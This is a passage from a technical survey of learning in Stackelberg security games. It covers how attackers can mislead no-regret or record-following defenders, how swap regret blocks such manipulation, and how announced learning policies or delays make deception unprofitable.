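The algorithm has to keep a score for every corner, which is impractical in a large game. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) proposes adding random noise to the record of attackers instead, as Chen and colleagues later did. This method's regret per round is at most $2\sqrt{k/T}$. With ten targets, five types and 10,000 rounds, this comes to 0.045, against about 0.44 for Balcan and colleagues' bound, ignoring its constant factor. However, the defender needs a way to find the best commitment against a known mixture of types, which is a hard problem in general.

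The defender also needs the list of attacker types, so "assume nothing" is an exaggeration. Balcan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low regret without one. In their example, the defender divides one guard between targets 1 and 3, spending a share *p* of the time at target 1. It loses 1 whenever the attacker picks target 1 or 3, guarded or not, and nothing when the attacker picks target 2. The first attacker picks target 2 only if *p* lies in one half of the range from 0 to 1, chosen by a coin toss. The next does so only if *p* lies in one half of that half, again chosen by a coin toss, and so on. Whatever the defender has learned, it has an even chance of being in the wrong half, so over *T* rounds it loses *T*/2 on average. Yet some value of *p* lies in all of the chosen halves, and the defender would have lost nothing by using it throughout.

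The list also does not stop an attacker from imitating one of the types on it. The defender can then settle on the best commitment against the imitated type and have no regret, no matter how much the deception has lowered the defender's payoff.

### When the attacker is the one who commits

A defender who uses exponential weights without announcing anything reacts to the past, which gives the attacker the advantage of moving first. Deng and colleagues prove that an attacker can always secure almost its full Stackelberg value against a no-regret defender, provided that none of the defender's actions is redundant (always matched or beaten by some mixture of its others). In every round, the attacker plays its best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the defender's best. Any other response adds to the defender's regret, so a no-regret defender can choose one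 only rarely.

In the two-target game, the attacker can attack A in 49% of rounds and B in the rest. Guarding B then loses slightly less than guarding A, so the defender ends up guarding B almost all the time. The attacker earns 3 × 0.49 = 1.47 a round and the defender −0.49. An informed defender who committed first would have held the attacker to 0.75. So a no-regret defender gives up about as much as it would to the best lie in the imitation model, even though this attacker doesn't pretend to be a different one.

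This is why the literature on manipulating learners uses the attacker's Stackelberg value, not the defender's, as its benchmark. A learning rule is non-manipulable if the attacker can't get more than this value in the long run by changing its strategy over time.

### Baiting a defender who follows the record

The rule from the feint-and-strike example, which plays whatever would have done best so far, is the easiest to manipulate. Ahmadi and colleagues show that the attacker's gain above its Stackelberg value, which they call the deception bonus, can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In another of their games, a guard can stand at the left or right gate or stay at home. The table lists the attacker's payoff first, and δ is a tiny positive number.

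| | Guard left | Guard right | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack left | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, δ |
| Attack right | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, δ |

An attacker who announces a fixed strategy can do no better than toss a fair coin. The guard then stays at home, and the attacker earns 0. Suppose the attacker instead alternates sides, starting on the right. The guard starts on the left, so the attacker wins. The record now favours guarding right, so the guard moves there, and the attacker wins on the left. The record is then even, and the guard stays at home because of δ. After the next attack on the right, the record favours guarding right again, and the guard moves there just as the attacker goes left. From then on, the attacker wins every other round, for an average of 1/2. The defender loses the same amount, which it could have avoided by staying at home.

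Ahmadi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to plan a sequence of attacks that comes within any constant factor of the best one, even in zero-sum games. In one of their games, the attacker wants a single large prize, and the payoffs that steer the defender are the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19. The attacker needs 12,901 rounds to prepare, because it can win the prize only when several running totals return to zero together. I don't expect this difficulty to protect a defender much. The same paper gives an exact method that runs in time polynomial in the number of rounds when the attacker has only a few actions.

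The attacker doesn't have to know the defender's rule exactly either. It can know only that the rule is one of $|\mathcal F|$ candidates, each of which depends on how often the attacker took each action in the last *m* rounds. For each candidate, Ahmadi and colleagues compute a sequence of 2*m* moves, the first *m* to set the defender up and the rest to profit. The attacker then treats the sequences as options in a bandit problem to learn which gives the highest payoff. It earns at least half of what it could have earned by knowing the rule, minus a loss of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal F|\,mT}+m$. With payoffs between 0 and 1, ten candidates, a memory of ten rounds and 10,000 rounds of play, the loss is around 1,000, ignoring constants. The method also requires a "blank" action that gives both sides a payoff of zero, so that the attacker can wipe the defender's memory, and many real conflicts won't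 have one.

Ahmadi and colleagues estimated the typical size of the bonus by generating 500 games for each setting, with payoffs drawn at random between −1 and 1, and computing the best deceptive sequence for each game. The bonus was substantially larger in zero-sum games than in games with unrelated payoffs, where it stayed low. It grew roughly linearly with the number of rounds in both types of game, and in zero-sum games it also rose with the number of actions.

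Deng and colleagues prove that a no-regret rule can't be manipulated in zero-sum games, which matters for security, where interests usually conflict. The large bonus arises because following the record is not a no-regret rule and makes the learner predictable. A defender in a zero-sum game can avoid it by switching to exponential weights.

### Steering a no-regret learner

Exponential weights can be manipulated in other games too. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) traces the problem to a property it calls mean-based. Over *T* rounds, a mean-based rule plays an action with probability at most γ if that action's total payoff is more than γ*T* behind the best total, where γ shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. Exponential weights, its version for partial feedback, and the usual rules that add noise to the record are all mean-based.

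In Braverman and colleagues' setting, the learner is a buyer who bids for one item each round, and the seller manipulates the buyer. The buyer's value for the item varies at random. If it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller who sticks to one price does best by charging 1/2, which earns the seller 1/4 a round and leaves the buyer with 1/8. Against a mean-based buyer, the seller can collect almost 1/2 a round, the item's entire average value. The seller first gives the item away when the buyer bids high, so that high bids have a high average payoff. It later charges high prices for those bids, and the buyer keeps making them until the losses use up the early gains. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the scheme to several buyers.

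The full scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth. If the buyer never does, the seller can still gain by lowering its minimum price over time, though it no longer gets everything. Braverman and colleagues cite some evidence that real bidders learn in a way that fits these models. In a study of advertising auctions on Bing, most bidders' behaviour was consistent with no-regret learning. This doesn't establish that the bidders used mean-based rules or that anybody exploited them.

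Deng and colleagues construct a small game in which the same trick works without any random values. The attacker chooses Up or Down, the defender chooses Left, Mid or Right, and *e* is a small positive number. The attacker's payoff again comes first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, *e* | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The attacker would like to play Down against Right. But if it openly plays Up with probability *p* below 1/2, the defender answers with Mid and the attacker gets −2. For *p* between 1/2 and 1/(1 + *e*), the defender answers with Right, but the attacker gets 2 − 4*p*, which is at most zero. For higher *p*, the defender plays Left and the attacker gets 0. The attacker's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

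Now let *e* = 0.1, and suppose the attacker plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. The defender's running totals are as follows.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 500 rounds of Up | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| After 50 rounds of Down | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| After 500 rounds of Down | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The defender plays Left until its lead runs out in round 550, and then switches to Right. Mid is the correct answer to Down, but it has to work off a deficit of 500 first and only catches up in the last round. The attacker earns 2 in each of the final 450 rounds, which averages 0.9 over the whole game and approaches 1 as *e* gets smaller. (This treats the defender as always playing the leading action. A true mean-based rule shifts more gradually, but over a long game the result is the same.)

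The defender has no regret, because its total payoff is zero and no single action would have earned more. The attacker gains a lot in this game while the defender loses very little compared with any fixed action, whereas the buyer in the auction loses its whole surplus. Manipulability measures how much the attacker gains, but how much the defender loses depends on the game.

Old rounds influence a mean-based rule for a long time, which can also hinder an attacker who doesn't know the defender's payoffs. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, against some mean-based rules, such an attacker may need a number of rounds exponential in the number of its actions to find a nearly optimal commitment. The paper shows that an accurate simulator of the defender reduces this to a polynomial number, at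 least when the attacker has a single best commitment and none of the defender's responses is confined to a tiny region. A defender running standard software would be easy to simulate. Relying on a prediction of the defender's payoffs is riskier, because the attacker can't in general guarantee both nearly its Stackelberg value if the prediction is good and low regret if it is bad.

### Swap regret

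The defender's mistake in the Up and Down game shows up if we look only at the 450 rounds in which it played Right. The attacker played Down in all of them, so Mid would have earned 450 more. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. It is

$$\max_{f}\;\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(u_t(f(a_t))-u_t(a_t)\bigr),$$

where *f* names a replacement for each action, possibly the action itself. Here the best rule replaces Right with Mid and leaves Left alone, which gives a swap regret of 0.45 a round. Ordinary regret allows only rules that replace every action with the same one.

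To keep swap regret low, a defender with *k* actions can run *k* copies of exponential weights, one for each action. The copy for Right learns what would have been better in the rounds when the defender plays Right. Because the copies' recommendations also affect which action the defender plays, the defender sets the probability of consulting each copy equal to the resulting probability of playing that copy's action. Suppose there are two actions, the first copy recommends action 1 with probability 0.9, and the second recommends it with probability 0.3. If the defender consults the first copy 75% of the time, it plays action 1 with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, as required. Each copy receives the round's payoffs multiplied by the probability of consulting it. According to Hartline, this method can keep swap regret below $2h\sqrt{(k\ln k)/n}$.

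Against such a defender, the attacker's plan fails soon after round 550. The copy for Right has almost no data from the first half of the game, so Mid has no deficit to make up. Because Mid earns 1 a round against Down, the copy recommends Mid, and the attacker starts losing 2 a round instead of gaining 2.

Deng and colleagues prove that a rule whose swap regret vanishes is non-manipulable in every finite two-player game of this kind. Hartline's version of the proof groups the rounds by the defender's action *b*. Let $\beta_b$ be the share of rounds in the group, $\alpha^b$ the attacker's mix of actions within it, and $\rho_b$ the amount per round that the defender could have gained there by switching to the best alternative. If $\rho_b=0$, then *b* is a best response to $\alpha^b$. The attacker could have had the same result by committing to $\alpha^b$, so it earned at most its Stackelberg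 value *V* in those rounds. If $\rho_b$ is positive, the attacker may have earned more, but the most it can earn is the solution of a linear program in which $\rho_b$ only loosens one constraint. The excess is therefore at most $C\rho_b$ for some constant *C* that depends on the game. Adding up the groups, and writing $U(\alpha^b,b)$ for the attacker's average payoff in each, gives

$$\sum_b \beta_b\,U(\alpha^b,b)\;\le\;\sum_b\beta_b\,(V+C\rho_b)\;=\;V+C\,r,$$

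where *r* is the defender's swap regret per round. As *r* goes to zero, the attacker's advantage does too.

If the defender has only two actions, any no-regret rule gives this protection. The possible swaps are always playing the first action, always playing the second, and exchanging the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps. In the two-target game, an attacker therefore cannot average more than 3/2 in the long run against a no-regret defender.

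In larger games, low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient to hold the attacker to its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to construct a game in which the attacker can exploit a rule that lacks it. The construction starts with a sequence of payoffs on which the defender's rule has a total swap regret of *R*. The attacker has one action for each set of payoffs in the sequence, and receives half of whatever the defender would have gained by making the best swap. A defender who best-responds to a fixed strategy has nothing to gain from swapping, so the attacker's Stackelberg value is at most zero, but the attacker gets *R*/2 in total by replaying the sequence. The resulting game may need very many attacker actions, so a rule with high swap regret can still be safe in the game that the defender actually faces.

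### How long the protection takes

The constant *C* can be very large. Hartline gives an example in which the defender barely cares about the choice that matters to the attacker:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, *e* |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The attacker's Stackelberg value is 0, because the defender plays Right whenever the attacker plays Up with positive probability. But if the attacker plays Up with probability *q*, playing Left instead of Right lowers the defender's payoff by only *qe*. A defender whose swap regret is still *r* might be playing Left throughout while the attacker plays Up with probability *r*/*e*, so *C* is 1/*e*.

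Suppose that *e* is 0.01 and that the defender has tuned its algorithm for payoffs between 0 and 1, as it would have to if the game had other outcomes with higher stakes. The guarantee then puts no useful limit on the attacker's average payoff for the first 55,000 rounds, because the attacker can't earn more than 1 a round anyway. If patrols change once a day, that is about 150 years. The limit takes about 5.5 million rounds to fall to 0.1. These are worst-case bounds, and a real defender may learn much faster.

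### Private information and several defenders

The equivalence between low swap regret and non-manipulability does not hold in Bayesian games, where players have private information, or in extensive-form games, where they make several moves in sequence. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) explain in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that the difficulty starts with defining a swap. A player who covers each of two checkpoints half the time might cover both on alternate days, or exactly one every day. A rule that replaces covering both with some other action changes the player's behaviour in the first case but not the second, even though each checkpoint is covered equally often.

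Profile swap regret considers every way of breaking the average record of play into combinations of fixed strategies, and uses the one that leaves the learner with the least regret. A learner is non-manipulable in these games if and only if it keeps this quantity low. Calculating the profile swap regret of a given record is NP-hard, but an efficient algorithm can keep it to order √*T* without calculating it. A defender could therefore run a safe rule but have no practical way to check whether someone else's rule is safe.

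When several defenders learn separately, an attacker may be able to manipulate the group even if every defender has low swap regret. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, where they consider sellers on an online marketplace whose owner wants to profit from how they learn. Learners who don't share random numbers choose independently within each round, but their choices can still become correlated over time. For example, two of them might both play one action in even rounds and another in odd rounds. An attacker who varies its own play can produce joint patterns that no fixed strategy would.

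Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this and still give each defender low swap regret. The defenders need to know one another's payoffs, but not the attacker's, and must compute a Nash equilibrium among themselves in every round. Computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can compute one in general, and the paper proves that any jointly non-manipulable no-regret rules face the same computational difficulty. If the defenders can share private random numbers, they can act as a single defender and avoid the problem. That may be realistic for the branches of one police force, but competing firms have legal and commercial reasons not to coordinate.

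### The cost of insisting on low regret

A defender usually knows something about its attackers, but a rule designed to work against any opponent doesn't use that knowledge. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) study a defender who knows the possible attacker types and how likely each is. The attacker knows its own type and the defender's algorithm, and uses both to plan its whole sequence of moves. They show how to compute the best no-regret algorithm for this defender in polynomial time.

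The method works with the long-run frequencies of each pair of actions, since these determine what both sides earn. The defender picks a pattern of joint play for each attacker type, so that each type prefers its own. It then follows whichever pattern the attacker chooses, and switches to a no-swap-regret rule if the attacker departs from it. The resulting algorithm can differ from the standard rules. In some games, another algorithm does at least as well as exponential weights against every type of attacker, and better against some. Without the no-regret requirement, finding the best algorithm appears to be much harder, and the method for that case is efficient only if the game is small or there are few types.

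Requiring no regret can lower the defender's payoff. In the two-target game, a patient attacker can hold every no-regret defender to a payoff of about −1/2. A defender who ignored the record and kept to its best commitment would earn about −1/4, even though its regret would be about 1/4 a round.

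## Decide in advance how learned information will be used

An attacker can't mislead a defender who ignores the record, but that defender must already know its best commitment. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender keep learning but commit in advance to how it will use the results. This commitment, which they call a policy, is a rule that sets the defender's coverage for each attacker type it might infer. The attacker knows the rule, and the defender chooses it so that the attacker gains little or nothing by lying.

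### Removing the reward for a lie

The attacker's best lie in the two-target game was to act as if A and B were equally valuable, which led the defender to play (1/2, 1/2) and doubled the attacker's payoff from 3/4 to 3/2. The defender could instead announce that it will play (1/2, 49/100) if the two values turn out to be equal, which leaves only a hundredth of the guard's time unused. An attacker who really valued the targets equally would then attack B, so a lying attacker has to attack B as well to avoid exposing the lie. That earns it about 1/2, which is less than it would get by being honest.

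Gan and colleagues suggest, as a first example, taking a hundredth off B's coverage whatever the defender learns, but this would hurt the defender against an honest attacker. With coverage of (3/4, 24/100), the attacker would earn 0.76 at B and 0.75 at A, so it would switch to B, and the defender's expected payoff would fall from −0.25 to −0.76. The defender therefore has to plan its responses to all the types together.

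In the poaching example from *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, a ranger who takes the poacher's behavior at face value earns nothing on average, because a poacher facing uneven prices pretends that they are even. Gan and colleagues keep the equal split of patrols for even prices, but have the ranger patrol area 2 slightly less, so that a poacher who keeps acting as if prices are even has to go there. A poacher who was only pretending would lose a third of a unit a round on average, whereas an honest one breaks even. The ranger's average payoff rises to about 0.25, compared with zero under the best single patrol schedule, so learning is worthwhile here even though the poacher is willing to lie.

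Announcing how the defender learns is not enough if its response stays the same. Güçlü and colleagues study a defender who publishes its method of estimating the attacker's type but always reacts to the estimate as if it were true. Over *T* rounds, with a manipulation budget of *C*, the defender's worst-case regret is at least of order

$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C,T\}\},$$

whatever method of estimation it uses. Better estimation doesn't solve the problem. If the defender can tell two similar types apart, an attacker of one type can profit by imitating the other.

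### Measuring how good a policy is

Comparing policies by what the defender earns against the worst possible attacker barely distinguishes between them. Gan and colleagues prove that no policy can earn more than the maximin payoff against the zero-sum type. A credulous defender already earns that much in the worst case, so no other policy can do better by this measure.

They instead compare the defender's payoff with what it would have earned from an honest attacker of the same type. The efficiency of a policy π is the lowest such ratio over all types on the list:

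$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{u^{d}(\pi(\beta_\theta))}{\hat u(\theta)}.$$

Here $\hat u(\theta)$ is the defender's payoff from its best commitment against an honest attacker of type θ, and $\beta_\theta$ is the type that an attacker of type θ does best to imitate, possibly its own. An efficiency of 1 means that the possibility of lying does not reduce the defender's payoff.

The ratio makes sense only if payoffs are never negative, so the defender first has to add a constant to all of them. If it adds 1 in the two-target game, the defender gets 3/4 when its opponent is honest and 1/2 when its opponent lies, so a credulous defender has an efficiency of 2/3. If it adds 10, the same defender has an efficiency of 0.97. Efficiency is useful for comparing policies within a game, but an efficiency close to 1 doesn't by itself show that the loss is small.

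### Computing the best policy

For a security game with a finite list of types, Gan and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. It checks whether any policy reaches a given efficiency ξ, and a halving search then finds the highest ξ that works. Each check has five steps:

1. Compute the best commitment against each type, and what the defender would earn from it if the attacker were honest.
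2. Sort the types by that payoff, highest first.
3. Take the types in order. For each target, find the lowest coverage that gives the defender at least ξ times its honest payoff and doesn't tempt any type already dealt with to imitate the current one.
4. Assign the current type to the target it would like best at those coverages. Cover each target at that level or at its level in the best commitment against this type, whichever is lower, so that the plan never needs more guards than the defender has.
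5. Check whether the finished policy has an efficiency of at least ξ.

In symbols, the lowest coverage in step 3 is

$$h_i=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\xi\,\hat u-p^d_i}{r^d_i-p^d_i},\ \max_{\theta}\frac{r^{\theta}_i-u_\theta}{r^{\theta}_i-p^{\theta}_i}\right\},$$

where the inner maximum covers the types already dealt with, $u_\theta$ is what the policy gives type θ, and $r^\theta_i$ and $p^\theta_i$ are that type's payoffs from success and failure.

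Suppose that in the two-target game A is worth either 3 or 1 to the attacker, B is always worth 1, and ξ = 1. The defender adds 1 to its payoffs, so its payoff from an attack equals the target's coverage. It first assigns the attacker who values A at 3 the usual coverage of (3/4, 1/4), with an attack on A. For the attacker who values A at 1, the defender needs coverage of at least 1/2 at whichever target is attacked. That coverage must also be at least 3/4 if the target is A, or 1/4 if it is B, so that the other type doesn't gain by imitating this one. The minimum is therefore 3/4 for an attack on A and 1/2 for an attack on B, and this attacker prefers B. The defender plays (1/2, 1/2) against this attacker and steers the attack to B, as in the opening example. The policy's efficiency is 1.

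No type gains by lying under the finished policy. Step 3 stops types early in the order from imitating later ones. Later types have no reason to imitate earlier ones either. If a later type preferred an earlier type's coverage, that coverage would meet both conditions for the later type too, because it gives the defender at least ξ times an honest payoff higher than the later type's and does not tempt the other early types. The algorithm would therefore have offered the later type something at least as good. Gan and colleagues also prove that the algorithm finds a policy that reaches ξ whenever one exists. They start from any such policy and replace its responses one at a time with the algorithm's, and the efficiency stays at ξ or above throughout.

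The method can handle each target separately only because of the structure of security games. In general Stackelberg games, finding the best policy is NP-hard. The proof uses vertex cover, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether *k* junctions are enough to touch every road in a network. The defender has one action for each junction and one spare. The attacker types include *k* blank types that will accept anything, so the policy can link each one to a junction. There is also one attacker type for each road, and the defender gets its full payoff against that type only if the type imitates a blank linked to one end of its road. A policy with an efficiency of 1 therefore exists exactly when *k* junctions are enough. That policy relies on the road types lying, so outside security games the best policy need not make honesty the attacker's best choice.

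*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* considers a defender who knows how likely each type of opponent is and wants the highest average payoff. In general games with *K* types, it is computationally hard to find a policy that comes within a factor much smaller than *K* of the best one. The problem becomes a linear program if the defender can randomise its response to each type and considers only policies that make honesty optimal for the opponent.

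### Long lists and unknown types

The efficiency of 1 in the two-target game depends on the short list of types. The table gives the efficiency when B is always worth 1 and the defender doesn't randomise its response to what it learns.

| Possible values of A | Credulous defender | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Anything from 1 to 3 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

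In the last row, the best policy is a fixed coverage of about (0.57, 0.43), and learning adds nothing. Every attacker who ends up attacking A will imitate whichever type faces the lowest coverage there, *a*, and those who attack B will likewise find the lowest coverage there, *b*. Some type on the list is indifferent between attacking A at coverage *a* and attacking B at coverage *b*. If this type answered honestly, the defender would play some commitment (*x*, *y*), and the type would attack whichever target was better for it. Attacking at *a* or *b* is at least as good for it as that, so *a* is at most *x* and *b* is at most *y*. Since *x* and *y* together need no more than one guard, neither do *a* and *b*. The defender could therefore play (*a*, *b*) from the start with the same result.

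Randomising can help the defender. Suppose the list contains one attacker who values A at 3 and B at 1, another with the reverse values, and a third who values both at 1. If the defender infers equal values, then whichever target it steers the attack to, one of the first two types would earn at least 3/2 by imitating the third. The efficiency is again 2/3. In such cases, Gan and colleagues' solution is to choose the target at random. If a coin toss decides which target the defender leaves slightly less protected, an imitator earns 3/2 half the time and 1/2 otherwise, or 1 on average. The defender can then make honesty as attractive as imitation by covering the target the attacker values at 3 with probability 2/3 instead of 3/4, which raises the efficiency to 8/9.

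For a defender without a list of types, Gan and colleagues propose a quantal-response policy. The defender plays the best commitment against whatever type it infers, but randomises which of the tied targets it steers the attack to. It chooses target *i* with probability

$$\sigma(i)=\frac{e^{\varphi u^d_i}}{\sum_j e^{\varphi u^d_j}},$$

where the sum covers the tied targets, $u^d_i$ is the defender's payoff from an attack on target *i*, and φ controls how strongly it favours the targets that suit it. An honest attacker doesn't mind, because the tied targets are worth the same to it. A liar does mind, because it wanted one of them in particular.

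This policy requires no computation beyond finding the usual best commitment, but it has no guarantee and helps the defender little in the two-target game. With φ = 10 and every lie available, the attacker's best lie is to act as if A were worth about 1.3. The attacker then earns 1.15, less than the 1.5 it gets against a credulous defender but more than the 0.75 it gets by being honest. The defender's expected payoff improves only from −0.50 to −0.46.

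### Policies in simulated games

In Gan and colleagues' simulations with 100 attacker types, a credulous defender, who simply believes the attacker, lost much only when the list of types always included the zero-sum type. The games had 50 targets and 10 guards, and each result is an average over at least 50 runs. When all the types were random, the quantal-response policy with φ = 10 did worse than the credulous policy. When the list included the zero-sum type, the optimal policy sometimes came close to an efficiency of 1, and the quantal-response policies usually fell between the optimal and credulous policies.

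The results may have been near-perfect partly because the lists were sparse. Each type consists of 100 payoffs, two for each target, so a list of 100 random types rules out most possible lies. In the two-target game, filling in the gaps between types made learning useless.

The simulations in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* use general games and average payoffs. There too, trusting the attacker usually lowered the defender's payoff only slightly, and Gan and colleagues suggest that lies that help the defender offset those that hurt it. The loss grew with the number of attacker types and was clearer when some types were much more hostile than others. Gan and colleagues also tested whether the policies depend too heavily on ties by requiring the attacker to prefer the intended response by a fixed margin. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.001 did not noticeably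 reduce the defender's payoff, a margin of 0.01 reduced it by 2–3%, and a margin of 0.1 reduced it by 20–40%.

### Policies for behavioural models

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, apply the same idea to a defender who knows the attacker's payoffs but has to estimate its rationality, λ. The attacker chooses a value of λ to imitate and sticks to it. Their example has these payoffs, with the defender's first:

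| | Attack target 1 | Attack target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard target 1 | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| Guard target 2 | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

Against an honest and rational attacker, the defender always guards target 1. The attacker attacks it anyway, so the defender gets 10 and the attacker gets 1. If the attacker chooses targets at random, the defender infers that λ = 0 and moves the guard to target 2, where the defender would lose 100 in an unopposed attack. The defender's expected payoff is then −9.5 and the attacker's is 4.5.

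A policy in this setting assigns a defence to each range of λ. The algorithm considers each value that the defender might want the attacker to imitate. If the attacker imitates any other value, the defender uses the strategy that minimizes the attacker's payoff. For the chosen value, the defender uses the strategy that maximizes its own payoff, provided the attacker earns at least as much there as it would by imitating any other value. The algorithm then keeps the value that gives the defender the highest payoff. In the example, the defender can guard target 1 whatever λ it infers. Attacking at random would then earn the attacker only 1/2, so the attacker goes back to attacking target 1, and the defender earns 10 again.

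Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on games with 20 to 100 targets, averaging over 100 games for each setting and using 50 values of λ from 0 to 10. Against a credulous defender, the attacker imitated a low λ, gained significantly and caused the defender a significant loss. With the policy, the defender recovered much of that loss, and the attacker imitated values close to 10, the most rational behaviour allowed. Computing a policy for 100 targets took about 25 minutes.

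These results assume that the attacker is only pretending to be careless. If the attacker in the example really were careless and attacked at random, always guarding target 1 would give the defender −45 a round, compared with −9.5 for guarding target 2.

*Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, 2021) allows for both honest attackers and one rational deceiver. As in the earlier study of partial deception, the defender can't tell their attacks apart and fits a single λ to the whole record. But it knows what share of the attacks came from the deceiver, so it can work out which true values of λ for the honest attackers could have produced that estimate.

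Butler and colleagues prove that those values form an interval. The more rational the honest attackers are, the higher the estimate that the deceiver finds it best to produce, or at least it is no lower. The defender can therefore find each end of the interval with a halving search. For each trial value, it computes the deceiver's best manipulation and compares the resulting estimate with the one it actually obtained. When there are few attacks, chance also affects the record, so the defender repeats the search with ten sets of random draws and keeps the smallest interval that contains all the results. It then chooses coverage that maximises

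$$f\,u^d_{\text{rational}}+\min_{\lambda}u^d(\lambda),$$

where *f* is the number of deceptive attacks per honest one, the first payoff comes from the deceiver's best response, and the minimum covers the whole interval.

In the earlier two-target example, a deceiver who added 45 false attacks to 100 honest ones brought the estimate of λ down almost to zero. The deceiver could have produced this record if the honest attackers' λ was anything from 0 to about 1. In the worst case, λ = 0, the defender loses 1/2 per honest attack under any coverage that uses the whole guard. The defender can therefore plan for the deceiver alone and return to (3/4, 1/4), which cuts the deceiver's payoff from about 1.125 to 0.75 per attack. If the honest attackers' λ is 1, this raises the defender's loss per honest attack only from 0.47 to 0.50.

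Butler and colleagues ran simulations with five past commitments and 50 honest attacks under each, averaging over at least 200 games. Their robust method significantly raised the defender's payoff and lowered the deceiver's. As the share of deceptive attacks grew, the defender's payoff fell slowly with this method but rapidly if the defender ignored the deception. The deceiver earned less when it controlled more of the attacks, because the defender knew its share and planned for it. Choosing the coverage took less than ten minutes with 500 targets, but searching for the interval reached a 100-minute limit in much smaller games.

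This method assumes that the deceiver expects a credulous defender, and the defender exploits that mistake. Butler and colleagues defend the assumption with evidence that people seldom reason many steps ahead. But a deceiver who expected the correction could choose different false attacks, and the true λ might then lie outside the interval.

### Making the policy credible

A policy deters lies only if the attacker knows about it and believes it. In the game where A may be worth 1, 2 or 3, the best policy covers A with probability 2/3 against an attacker who reveals that A is worth 3. This rewards the attacker for being honest by letting it earn 1 instead of 3/4. But once the attacker has revealed its type, the defender would do better to raise the coverage to 3/4. An attacker who expects this will imitate the type that values A at 2, and the policy fails. The defender therefore needs a way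 to bind itself to a response it will later want to change.

Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker learns the policy from long experience or from an announcement. An attacker who relies on experience learns only how the policy applies to lies that somebody has already tried. An announcement covers every type, but the attacker has to trust it.

A defender that keeps its payoffs secret still needs a policy for using what it learns. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) shows how an attacker who doesn't know those payoffs can work out its best lie. The attacker tries out false preferences, sees which commitments the defender makes in response, and infers enough about the defender's payoffs to plan the deception.

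Most of these policies also assume that a liar keeps up its pretence. In the opening example, an attacker who claims to value the targets equally must attack B for about 1/2 to keep up the pretence, but it could attack A for 3/2 instead. If the defender treats such an attack as proof that A is worth 3 and never believes the attacker again, the attacker gains 3/4 once. If the defender forgets, or can't tell one attacker from another, the attacker can do this repeatedly. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan and colleagues leave this case open, though they expect that a policy could still guarantee as much as the best fixed commitment. A defender can also wait before acting on what it has learned, so that the attacker loses more by keeping up the pretence.

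## Learn slowly, so that misleading the defender does not pay

If the defender reacts late enough, an attacker who discounts the future can't recover the payoff it gives up by misleading the defender. Haghtalab and colleagues use this to build a general method. The defender waits before using what it has observed, so the attacker's best plan is to respond almost honestly. The defender also learns with an algorithm that tolerates small errors, and it doesn't need a policy for every type the attacker might imitate.

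Attackers may discount future payoffs because they don't expect to be around for long. An attacker with a 10% chance of leaving after each round, for example, should value a payoff in the next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now.

### How long to wait

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the defender's commitment in each round depends only on attacks that are at least *D* rounds old. Take an attacker whose plan gives up more than ε in some round. It could best-respond in that round instead and carry on as planned for the next *D* − 1 rounds. The defender's commitments in those rounds are the same either way, so the attacker loses nothing there. After that the defender may react, but even if the reaction cut the attacker's payoff from 1 to 0 for ever, the loss would be worth only

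$$\gamma^{D}+\gamma^{D+1}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}=H\gamma^{D},\qquad H=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

If this is at most ε, the attacker gains by making the change, so its original plan was not optimal. Since $\gamma^D$ is at most $e^{-D/H}$, a sufficient delay is

$$D=H\ln\frac{H}{\varepsilon},$$

rounded up. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, *H* is 10 and the delay is 10 ln 1,000, or 70 rounds. The argument also covers elaborate schemes with many lies, because the attacker could improve any plan at the point where it contains a costly one.

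In the two-target game, payoffs go up to 3, so an ε of 0.01 corresponds to 0.03. When the defender covers A with probability *c*, the attacker's payoffs from A and B differ by |3 − 4*c*|. A false answer can therefore be worthwhile for the attacker only if *c* is between 0.7425 and 0.7575, and the halving search still finds the switching point to within 0.0075. The attacker who wanted to seem indifferent between A and B would immediately lose 0.6 at a coverage of 0.6, in return for a gain of 3/4 a round that starts 70 rounds later and is worth less than 0.005 today.

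As with the policies in the previous section, the attacker has to believe that the defender will keep to its plan. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party that withholds reports of the attacks for *D* rounds.

### Delaying and batching

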